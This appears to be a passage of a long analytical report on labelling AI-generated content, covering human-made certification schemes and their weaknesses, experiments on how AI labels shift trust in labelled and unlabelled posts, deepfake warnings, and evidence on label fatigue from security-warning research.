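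Someone can defeat a keystroke log by retyping AI text, much as photographing a screen defeats a signed photo. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 90,000-word AI novel takes about 38 hours. That is enough to deter someone producing 200 novels a year, but not someone who wants one prize or book contract. Straight copying would look suspicious because real writers pause and revise, but a patient cheat could fake the pauses and revisions, or get a program to do it.

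Companies have begun filming handmade work for publicity. In October 2026 Apple promoted footage of people stitching a "Welcome Home" logo by hand for an event, and the writer Benjamin Mayo complained that every piece of art a company publishes now comes with a "proof-of-human video". Gruber (2026), in *‘Proof-of-Human’*, liked the term and saw such footage as a way for companies to stand out. A company with a film crew can produce this footage far more easily than a freelance illustrator can.

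Good recordings of an artist at work don't always convince people that the art is human-made. The illustrator David Revoy draws every piece by hand and shares time-lapse videos, yet *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) collects dozens of comments that accused the work of being AI-generated or were unsure whether it was. We can't tell from these comments how many people the videos did convince. But a time-lapse on an artist's own page doesn't help someone who sees the picture elsewhere, and few people will look for it before they comment.

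Some services store their certificates on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This doesn't prove that a certificate is true, just as a valid signature doesn't prove that a photo is real. If a cheat fooled the person who issued the certificate, the blockchain preserves the mistake. Thomas Beyer of the University of California was therefore wrong to tell The Verge that tokens issued to verified creators would make authenticity "mathematically guaranteed".

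### Detector checks before publication

Detectors cost much less than auditors. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet* that in November 2026 Press Gazette, a British journalism trade publication, began checking its articles and images for signs of AI before publishing them. The certificate, MadeByHumans, comes from Press Gazette's own joint venture with Flip-Pay, so "independently verified" overstates its independence.

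A check like this works best where AI text is rare, which is also where it is least needed. The detector in the earlier table catches 90% of AI text. In a newsroom where 9% of articles contain AI text, a pass from that detector would raise the chance that an article is human-written from 91% to 99%. On a site where 90% of articles contain AI text, an article that passed would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of being human-written.

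Those figures apply only if writers submit their text once. A freelancer with access to the same detector can keep rewording an AI draft until it passes. If each version had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing, at least one of ten versions would pass 65% of the time. Honest writers also adapt to detectors. The Reuters Institute describes some who deliberately add typos or mannerisms to seem human, but a chatbot can add these on request too.

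| Method | What someone checks | Cost | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free badge | Nothing | Little or nothing | Download it |
| Human Authored mark | The author's identity | Free for members, otherwise $10 a title | Sign a false declaration |
| Review of drafts | The history of the manuscript | An auditor's time | Generate the drafts |
| Recording | How the text or picture took shape | Some effort and privacy | Copy from another screen |
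| Detector check | Patterns in the finished work | Software | Reword until it passes |

Anyone can also copy a scheme's logo without being certified. Trevor Woods, chief executive of the certification company Proudly Human, told The Verge that the company can't prevent this, though it makes its certificates easy to verify and would take persistent offenders to court.

### When a shop or platform asks for proof

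A marketplace can demand evidence from everyone who wants to sell there. Etsy, an online shop for handmade goods, now wants proof that a human was involved, according to *Etsy cracks down on AI slop listings* (Mehrotra, 2026). A seller who refuses risks losing access to Etsy's customers, whereas an author without a Human Authored mark can still sell the book. But proof of involvement is a weak test, because even typing a prompt counts as involvement.

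Music services have found it easier to verify artists than songs. In April 2026, Spotify introduced badges for artists whose identity and authenticity it has confirmed, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). In 2025, an AI project called The Velvet Sundown posed as a human band and gained millions of streams within weeks. The badges make such impersonation harder, but a verified singer can still release a song that a machine composed.

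Two guest articles on the music-business site Hypebot criticise labels and distributors that call themselves "human-first". *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) calls for a neutral standard, with distributors enforcing disclosure. *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), published a month later, argues for independent certification. Distributors are well placed to enforce a rule because they handle songs before the streaming services do, but, like the Authors Guild, they would have difficulty finding out who was lying.

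### How much AI help is too much?

Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher quoted in PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026), says that AI is now built into so many tools that it's hard to establish what "AI-free" means. The schemes set different limits on AI use. Not By AI allows up to a tenth of the content to be machine-made, without specifying whether that means words, ideas or hours of work. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* described an earlier service that counted a work as human-authored if people had created half of it. Books By People accepts AI only for jobs like spelling and formatting.

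The large record companies have been even vaguer. Universal, Sony and Warner proposed keeping AI songs out of the charts unless they are "substantially human made", but wouldn't tell The Verge what that meant, according to *The label is coming for your product*, a blog post by the design company ZURB. Wright (2026), in *AI Labels Could Be Coming to Music Streaming Platforms Soon*, reports that the recording industry's trade bodies have also proposed separate labels for songs that AI generated entirely and songs in which people used AI for specific parts. This would at least give partly machine-made songs their own category.

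Nearly everyone permits spelling correction, but translation is harder. The Authors Guild treats a translation as a separate work that needs its own certificate, so if a novelist writes a book in French and has AI translate it into English, the mark can cover the original but not the translation. Since the EU's guidelines exempt translation from marking, an English reader could buy the AI translation with no AI label on it and a truthful note that the original was human-authored.

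AI help with research and planning leaves no trace in the text, and the Authors Guild has tightened its rules on such help. When the Guild launched its mark in January 2025, authors could use AI for research or brainstorming as long as a human wrote the text. Under its current rules, they may use AI for brainstorming only "at a very high level", and using it to develop characters and plot falls outside the spirit of the mark. Proudly Human still permits early brainstorming, according to BriefGlance's *Human-Certified*.

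Suppose a novelist worked out the plot with a chatbot and then wrote every sentence alone. The book would have qualified for the Guild's mark in 2025, probably shouldn't have it now, and can still carry a Not By AI badge. A scrupulous author would leave the Guild's mark off, but a less careful one who worked the same way might sign the form.

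## How people judge labelled and unlabelled content: experiments

A label or certificate is useful only if people draw sensible conclusions from it. Bayes' rule gives the conclusion a careful reader should reach, but hardly anyone applies it while scrolling, so researchers have run experiments to find out what people do conclude.

### True and false claims, with real and AI images

Whether an image is AI-made doesn't determine whether the story it illustrates is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge the two separately. They showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU the same 24 simulated social media posts, each with an image and a claim. Half the images were AI-made and half the claims were true, in every combination, and participants said whether they believed each claim.

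A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For another group, the researchers mislabelled a third of the posts, leaving some AI images unlabelled and putting the label on some real photographs.

Labels helped people reject false claims illustrated with AI images, which they did 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But labels also led to more mistakes on other kinds of post. The published odds ratios imply that people in the groups with labels were roughly five percentage points less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and roughly three points less likely to reject false claims with real photographs. Participants seem to have taken a label as a hint that the claim was false, and the absence of one as a hint that it was true.

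The researchers also calculated each person's sensitivity, which is zero for someone who accepts true and false claims equally often and rises as they get better at telling them apart. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how sceptical the participants were, this corresponds to accepting about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels clearly didn't make people better at judging claims overall. Sandra Höltervennhoff's summary is that people become "more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate" (Koltermann, 2026, *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*).

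People kept relying on labels when a third of the posts were mislabelled, and they were bad at noticing the errors. When asked afterwards, 72% of that group thought they had seen AI images without a label, as did 67% of the group whose labels were all correct. The question may have prompted this belief, but the answers suggest that people can't tell from their feed how complete a platform's labelling is. About three quarters of those who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

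The Debrief reported that an AI label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible in an experiment with more than 400 people, published in the Journal of Science Communication. Perhaps some readers associate AI with neutrality or expertise on scientific subjects. Labels also hurt true content in the larger experiments with images, but those experiments didn't show that labels help false content.

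### Credit for unlabelled posts

Before AI labels were common, researchers found that putting warnings on some content raises belief in the rest. In their first experiment with fact-checkers' warnings, Pennycook and colleagues found that a warning lowered belief in a headline by about 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and raised belief in headlines without one by about 1.1 points. Larger, more noticeable warnings strengthened both effects, and the increase remained about a third the size of the decrease. Adding "verified" tags to true headlines removed the increase for unlabelled headlines, as their model predicts. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked early on whether AI labels would have a similar "implied un-manipulated effect".

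Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found that labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI images. An "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations, or 9 points on a 100-point scale. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, or 1.9 points.

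That rise isn't necessarily a mistake. In the groups with labels, three of the nine unlabelled images were AI-made, compared with six of all twelve. A reader who knew this should have raised the estimated chance that an unlabelled image was authentic from 50% to 67%. Nobody told the participants these proportions, and their ratings weren't exactly probabilities, but the ratings rose only about a ninth as much. The rise was 2.4 points for authentic images and 1.1 for AI ones, which would mean that labels mostly helped, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

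*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labelling only some content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced people's belief in posts with AI images and their willingness to share them, even when the posts' claims were true.

*It Works When It Works* found that labelling some images had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. The paper suggests that seeing labelled images made people more inclined to think a later unlabelled one was human-made, but also more suspicious of images in general, and that these two effects roughly cancelled out. If so, labels in a real feed could make people either more or less likely to mistake unlabelled AI images for human-made ones, depending on how suspicious they already are.

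Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, report that labels have limited broader effects. In mid-2024, they gave 3,861 British adults one news article each about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For about half the participants, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about online misinformation.

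The disagreement is mostly about what "spillover" means. Each person in the British study read a single article, so nobody judged an unlabelled article after seeing a labelled one. The study shows that one label doesn't make people noticeably more worried about misinformation, but it can't show whether labels make other posts seem more credible. It might also have missed an effect as small as the German one. With one rating per person, an experiment needs about 4,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift of 0.057 standard deviations, but this one had about 1,900.

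The type of content may also matter. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines and found no extra belief in unlabelled ones. The evidence that unlabelled items gain false credit is therefore much better for images than for text.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on labelled items | Effect on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 in the US and EU | People believed both true and false claims less | People believed false claims with real photographs more |
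| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 in Germany | Authenticity down 0.27 standard deviations | Authenticity up 0.057 standard deviations |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 over two experiments | Less authentic, and less believed even when true | More authentic |
| *It Works When It Works* | Two online experiments | Less human involvement, but equally true | Almost none |
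| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 in Britain | Accuracy down 0.16 on a five-point scale | Not tested |

When pictures have no labels, people are more likely to think a human made the ones they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were made by AI. The median participant got 60% right. People judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else said so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. This held for AI-made favourites too. The data can't show whether people credit a human because they like a picture or like it because they think a human made it. Either way, there is a good chance that people will mistake an unlabelled AI picture they enjoy for human work.

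### Persuasion after people believe the label

A message can still persuade people who know that AI wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the message and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds, how accurate they found the message or whether they intended to share it.

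I wouldn't call this a failure of labelling. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, and *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) notes that the messages were deliberately based on facts. The data are also from 2024. The result would be more troubling for messages that readers could believe only by trusting the writer.

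A deepfake confession is different because the video is supposed to be the evidence, so it should count for nothing if it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, using videos in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. Many of them still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning.

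The setup probably made this more likely. According to the supplement to an earlier version, *Seeing is Believing*, the video in the first two experiments was a one-minute clip of a fictional local politician, John Carter, talking in a bar. Participants knew almost nothing else about him, so they had little except the fake to judge his guilt by. People would have much more to weigh against a deepfake of a politician they had followed for years.

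Familiarity may not protect a politician completely, though. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake. Fact-checks didn't undo all the damage. More reasons for doubt may not help either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* used a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and found that undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning work better. A platform that labels a deepfake and leaves it up should therefore expect it to do some harm, even if every viewer reads and believes the label.

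### What "AI-generated" suggests to readers

Readers may distrust labelled content partly because they overestimate AI's role in it. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label made people trust headlines less, even true or human-written ones, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, Meta's "AI info" tag doesn't show how much AI contributed.

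This assumption especially disadvantages partly machine-made work. For *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout. The creator considered these edits minor and had not disclosed them, and worried that a label would make viewers assume the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past.

A harm label might avoid this problem by not addressing how much AI did, but the evidence on whether it works better is mixed. In the German experiment, one group saw "Misleading" instead of "AI-generated". The two labels reduced perceived authenticity by almost the same amount, 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations. However, the smaller text beneath both labels mentioned AI, so the comparison doesn't show what a harm label would do without that information. Pawelczyk and colleagues also cite an earlier American experiment in which "Manipulated"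 lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, nearly twice as much as "AI-generated". All the images in that study were misleading, so it could not show how much "Manipulated" would lower belief in an honest picture.

More detail about the AI's role seems to help readers understand a label. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, participants found more detailed labels clearer and trusted them more, and the added detail did not reduce engagement. But LeeYouk cites an experiment on news in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more but made them less trusting and less willing to subscribe. These readers had said they preferred detail. A publisher could reasonably conclude that the most informative label is bad for business.

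LeeYouk also built a feed in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI changed and explain why they used it. Viewers can blur those parts. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the viewers reported becoming more aware of partial edits. Liking a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust the picture more, which is sensible, since a creator can be candid about the editing and wrong about the event. The test was small, and the creators knew researchers were studying their disclosures. They would have much less reason to fill in the details in an ordinary feed.

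### What disclosure costs

The penalty often falls on the person who disclosed the AI use. Researchers at New York University tested labels on political advertisements before the 2024 US election. Scott Brennen, who led the team, told Marketplace that the labels hurt candidates who used generative AI (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). LeeYouk describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed AI use lost trust, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. Even when a law requires disclosure, people who comply may therefore look worse than people who hide their AI use and aren't caught.

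*The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 207 people. An AI label made a news source seem less credible whatever the topic, but it made people less willing to share the news only when it was political.

Labels seem to affect engagement less than trust. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Only some saw a credit for the photograph or a label on the AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. People later had trouble remembering where the picture had come from, so many may have paid no attention to the label.

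*It Works When It Works* found that labels had no effect on how people said they would engage with images, but *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that people were less willing to share labelled posts. A label probably won't destroy a creator's audience, but there is good evidence that creators should expect to lose some trust.

### Calling real footage fake

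As people learn that AI can fabricate convincing videos, someone caught on camera can more plausibly claim that a real video is fake. Researchers call the benefit of this claim the liar's dividend. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) describes it as one of two ways deepfakes damage authentic video. The other is a general loss of trust in anything people see online.

Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the effects of false accusations by attaching misinformation and deepfake labels to an authentic political speech. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the study found that such labels can make authentic content less credible.

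Denials by politicians have had more mixed results. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and hypothetical responses to them. Politicians gained support by falsely calling a story misinformation when participants had read about the scandal, but the tactic was largely ineffective when participants had seen video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was common, and voters who have since seen many convincing fakes may find the excuse more believable.

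Warnings about deepfakes can make it easier to dismiss real videos as fake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which warnings made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because viewers couldn't reliably tell them apart. People are often too sceptical already. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' own survey rejected more than half of the true claims.

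A mistaken AI label on a real photograph might help someone deny what the photograph shows. The survey found no clear evidence that such labels made people doubt real photographs, but the test was weak because only a third of the real photographs in the mislabelled group carried one. Some of the 18 people in the researchers' focus groups were surprised to learn that real photographs could get AI labels. One group worried that mislabelled historical photographs could weaken people's belief in events such as the Holocaust.

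None of these experiments tested a politician's denial together with an accurate AI label on a slightly edited photograph. Young and colleagues describe this attack, which should be more persuasive than a denial alone because the politician can point to the platform's own label.

### Feeds that are mostly AI-made

To find out how people would judge posts in a mostly synthetic feed, researchers would need to vary the proportions of labelled and AI-made posts that different groups see. No known study has done that, including the experiments described here. Höltervennhoff and colleagues labelled 12 of 24 posts in both of their label groups, because they moved every label they removed from an AI image onto a real photograph. Pawelczyk and colleagues always labelled three of 12 posts. The British study and the persuasion experiment didn't use a feed.

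*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has the closest design. Its participants imagine a platform that automatically labels AI content, and some also learn that the system can miss AI posts and mislabel human ones. Everyone then judges the same four posts. The comparison can show whether people trust unlabelled posts less once they know that AI posts can go unlabelled, but not whether they adjust by the right amount.

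People can't work out the right amount from the labels alone. As with the label counts in the platform audits, 12 labels in a feed of 40 posts could mean the platform caught all 12 AI posts or a third of 36. An experiment that varied only the number of labels would therefore measure people's assumptions about the platform as much as their reasoning.

The published averages could also have different implications as AI content spreads. In the German experiment, labels raised the perceived authenticity of six real images by 2.4 points each and of three unlabelled AI images by 1.1 points each, so most of the extra trust went to real images. In a feed of 100 images where 90 are AI images and half of those are labelled, 10 real images and 45 AI images would be unlabelled. If people responded in the same way, about two thirds of the extra trust would go to AI images.

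Labels could also do more harm to true content in future. Half the labelled claims in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues were false, but most AI content in an ordinary feed may be harmless. The survey's effect sizes imply that if half the claims were false, labels on 100 posts with AI images would prevent about 1.4 mistakes and cause about 2.5. If only five of the 100 were false, the labels would prevent almost none and cause about five. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites, so they created some by rewriting the captions of false posts. True claims with AI images are likely to become much more common.

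People might also stop treating AI as a bad sign. Wang and colleagues explained generative AI to half their participants before showing them the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points in that group and about 0.24 points in the other. If a short explanation can make that much difference, years of ordinary use could reduce the label's effect further. That would be fairer to honest creators, but it would also weaken the warning on false posts, because people in these experiments mostly treated the label as a reason for doubt.

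Short surveys can't show which of these changes will matter most, or whether people will keep noticing labels they see every day. Participants in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues spent about ten minutes on it and knew they had to spot false claims. They learned which posts were false and which had AI images only after they had judged them all. A better experiment would vary the share of AI content and the label coverage separately over several sessions, and tell some participants after each session which unlabelled posts had been AI-made.

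## Whether people stop noticing frequent labels: evidence on label fatigue

The experiments on AI labels lasted minutes, but people who use Instagram every day could see thousands of labels a year. Irfan predicts that they will have "eyes trained to scroll past" the labels, even during an election.

Label fatigue can mean several things. People may stop seeing a repeated notice, or they may see it but no longer act on it. Companies may also label nearly everything to be safe, so that the label no longer distinguishes one item from another. A brighter design could help people who have stopped seeing a label, but it can't help if the label is on everything. Irfan has no data on what will happen with AI labels, and the best evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have studied repeated warnings for years.

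### What repetition does to attention

Psychologists call it habituation when people's response to something weakens with repetition. It can begin quickly. In brain scans, activity in the visual areas drops sharply the second time someone sees a warning.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed habituation over a working week. They scanned 15 people for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, among pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. An eye tracker counted how many times their gaze settled on a spot. The average fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, and more than half of the drop came by the second day. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to stop the decline. Attention fell more slowly for warnings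 that kept changing their colour, symbol or animation.

People were still looking at the warnings on the fifth day, but the rating task nearly required them to, and they may not have read them. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a message many times in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Someone who has seen "AI modified" on hundreds of retouched photos could similarly miss "AI generated" on a fake.

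AI labels attract attention at first. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* recorded a larger early brain response to faces with a label than to faces without one, with no clear difference between "AI" and "human" labels. But participants had four seconds to view each face, longer than people spend on many posts in a feed, and a laboratory session can't show whether the response would last for months.

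### From seeing to acting

Vance and colleagues also tested whether people keep obeying warnings. They built an app store, told 102 students it belonged to someone else, and asked them to install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a notice listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers instructed the students to refuse any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on these permissions and knew they could lose course credit for ignoring them.

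At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. Refusals fell even though the students saw fewer than five warnings a day. By comparison, someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day would see 50 AI labels if half the posts were AI-made and a third of those were labelled.

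The study doesn't show how much of this decline came from inattention. About two thirds of the notices listed only harmless permissions, and the researchers had checked that all the apps were safe, so students who installed one with risky permissions suffered no harm. They may have learned that the warnings didn't matter much. In a survey afterwards, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, so they still cared about them in principle.

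Cookie banners are a more familiar example of notices that people see and dismiss. Irfan cites experiments in which many people got into the habit of accepting cookies on every site, and the banner's design strongly affected their choices. People can hardly miss a banner that often covers part of the page, but reading it seldom seems worth the trouble.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made a broader case against mandatory disclosure in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. They argued that lawmakers judge each disclosure separately, while people have to deal with all of them. Reading 50 AI labels a day at two seconds each would take about ten hours a year, though each label alone seems a trivial burden. People would face these labels on top of the cookie banners, privacy policies and terms of service they already skip.

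This argument doesn't show that people ignore every frequent warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Chrome and Firefox data to study how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Most people heeded the warning for five of the six types. The table shows how often they continued to the site anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
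| Site may be a phishing scam | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Chrome's identity warning was the most common of the six. It appeared 16.7 million times, compared with 386,350 for Chrome's phishing warning. People dismissed its most frequent version, for a certificate from an unknown issuer, most often and fastest. They ignored it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, though they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site worked before.

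Accuracy probably matters as well. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many identity warnings appeared because honest sites had set up their certificates badly. Chrome also repeated the warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could skip it once someone had accepted the site. A person who turned away from one site and visited another nine times would ignore 90% of the warnings in Chrome but 50% in Firefox.

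Design also affected whether people heeded warnings. Google later changed the look of Chrome's identity warning, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. A redesign probably wouldn't have helped this much if people had simply become numb to warnings, unless part of its effect came from novelty.

### Warnings on everything

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state links to cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses that leave out a required warning face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue them. A sign costs very little, so many businesses put one up without checking whether they need it. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans roast. The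 state exempted coffee the following year.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 products contain a worrying amount of some chemical. If only the makers of those 100 add a warning, shoppers can identify all of them. If half of the other 900 makers also add one to be safe, 550 products carry the warning, and only 18% of those contain a worrying amount. If every maker adds one, the figure falls to 10%, the same as for a product picked at random, so it is sensible for shoppers to ignore the warning.

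Companies that supply AI tools in the EU have a similar incentive to mark too much. Publishers have more reason to limit visible labels because they can lose readers' trust. Viewers see the effects of over-marking if platforms turn every mark into a label, as Meta did with retouched photographs in 2024.

When almost every picture carries an AI label, the label does little to help people judge whether a picture shows a real event.

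### How AI labels differ from security warnings

An AI label is usually a line of small text that requires no action, unlike a browser warning, which fills the screen and forces a decision. Meta's label gets only about six taps per 100,000 displays, but this is not evidence of fatigue, because someone who reads "AI info" on a cartoon and keeps scrolling has used the label correctly.

It also means that many people may never notice an AI label. Akhawe and Felt review earlier laboratory studies of security notices that didn't interrupt users. In one, none of 16 people looked at the browser's lock icon while browsing normally. In another, a simulated phishing attack fooled 90% of people who saw Internet Explorer's unobtrusive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. Readers in the experiment by Adena and colleagues had trouble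 remembering a picture's origin after seeing one article. Repetition may make this worse, but it isn't the main reason people overlook small labels.

The closest test of repeated labels in a social media feed is a worldwide experiment Meta ran on its COVID-19 labels. Meta's software put a label linking to reliable information on any post that seemed to discuss the disease, whether the post was true or false. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes the experiment in an opinion on Meta's pandemic rules. One group saw the labels without any limit. Other groups saw each label at most once every three days, at most once every 30 days, or never.

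People in the 30-day group clicked through to the information at the highest rate and spent the longest looking at each label. Misinformation did not rise significantly in any of the groups with fewer labels, including the one with none. In December 2022, Meta began showing everyone each label at most once every 30 days, and it later dropped the labels.

This is good evidence from real feeds that people pay less attention to labels they see often. But showing fewer labels can raise the click rate and still reduce the total number of clicks. If someone saw 30 labels a month and clicked on 1% of them, a single monthly label would need a 30% click rate to produce as many clicks. And if removing the labels made no measurable difference to misinformation, they may have done little to reduce it even when people noticed them.

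No known study has followed people through weeks of AI labels and reported the results. Wang and colleagues say that repeated labels may affect people differently from the single label in their experiment, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues leave the effect of repeated exposure on trust in labels for future research. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* is a registered trial on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform. It has one control group and four groups with different AI labels, and will examine how people accept and interact with the content. A trial on a working platform could capture habits that a ten-minute survey misses, if it runs for long enough.

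### What rarity does to judgement

People are bad at finding rare things, so making labels, and the things they warn about, as rare as possible may not be best. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. At those rates, people searching 1,000 pictures would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first case and 3 of 10 in the second.

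Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. A moderator looking for a few dangerous fakes among thousands of harmless posts has a similar job. The finding is less relevant to labels themselves, which appear in a fixed place, so people don't have to search for them. In Meta's COVID-19 experiment, people looked longest at the labels they saw least often.

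When something becomes rare, people can also start counting more things as examples of it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 6%, people started calling purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to resist it. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening.

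Because people had only two answers to choose from, this experiment also tests whether they narrow a category as it becomes more common, which is what matters for AI content. As the share of blue dots fell to 6%, the share of other dots rose from 50% to 94%, and people became less willing to put a borderline dot in the larger group. PsyPost's *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* (2022) reports a similar effect in judgements of women's bodies, which the researcher Devine connects to the many thin women in the media. If pictures work the same way, people in a mostly synthetic feed would accept more borderline images as real.

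In visual search, however, people are usually readier to say they have found a target when targets are common, so people in a mostly synthetic feed would dismiss more real photographs as AI. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) explains that feedback can determine which effect occurs. People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to miss rare targets, while people who don't tend to count more things as the rare kind. Someone scrolling through a mostly synthetic feed, where real photographs are the rare kind, seldom learns whether they judged an image correctly, which suggests they would accept more AI images as real. But an accurate AI label is a form of feedback, so labelling could lead people to dismiss more real photographs as AI instead. No known study has tested either prediction on AI images.

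### Showing fewer or better labels

Meta could limit its COVID-19 labels to one a month because they all led to the same general information, but an AI label describes one particular post. If Instagram showed AI labels only once a month, the other AI posts would look like unlabelled photographs.

A platform can instead stop labelling harmless edits. Meta took a partial step toward this in 2024 by making the labels on AI-edited content less prominent. MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools* objected that this might mislead users further. The concern is reasonable, because an edit can completely change a picture's meaning.

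Labelling only content that could deceive people would cut the number of labels much further. If a daily feed has 150 AI posts and six of them could mislead someone about something important, a platform could show six labels instead of 150. With so few labels, it could make each one hard to miss. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) reports that AI labels don't significantly reduce people's enjoyment of light content such as humorous videos, but lower the perceived quality of news and political content whether or not it is good. Labels can therefore do harm by making people think less of accurate news reports.

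Meta already uses a stronger notice on posts that fact-checkers rate "false" or "altered". A screen covers the post until the viewer clicks. According to the Oversight Board, 10% of Facebook users and 43% of Instagram users uncovered such posts over 90 days in late 2022. Some of the others would have scrolled past anyway, but a screen stops more people than a line of small text.

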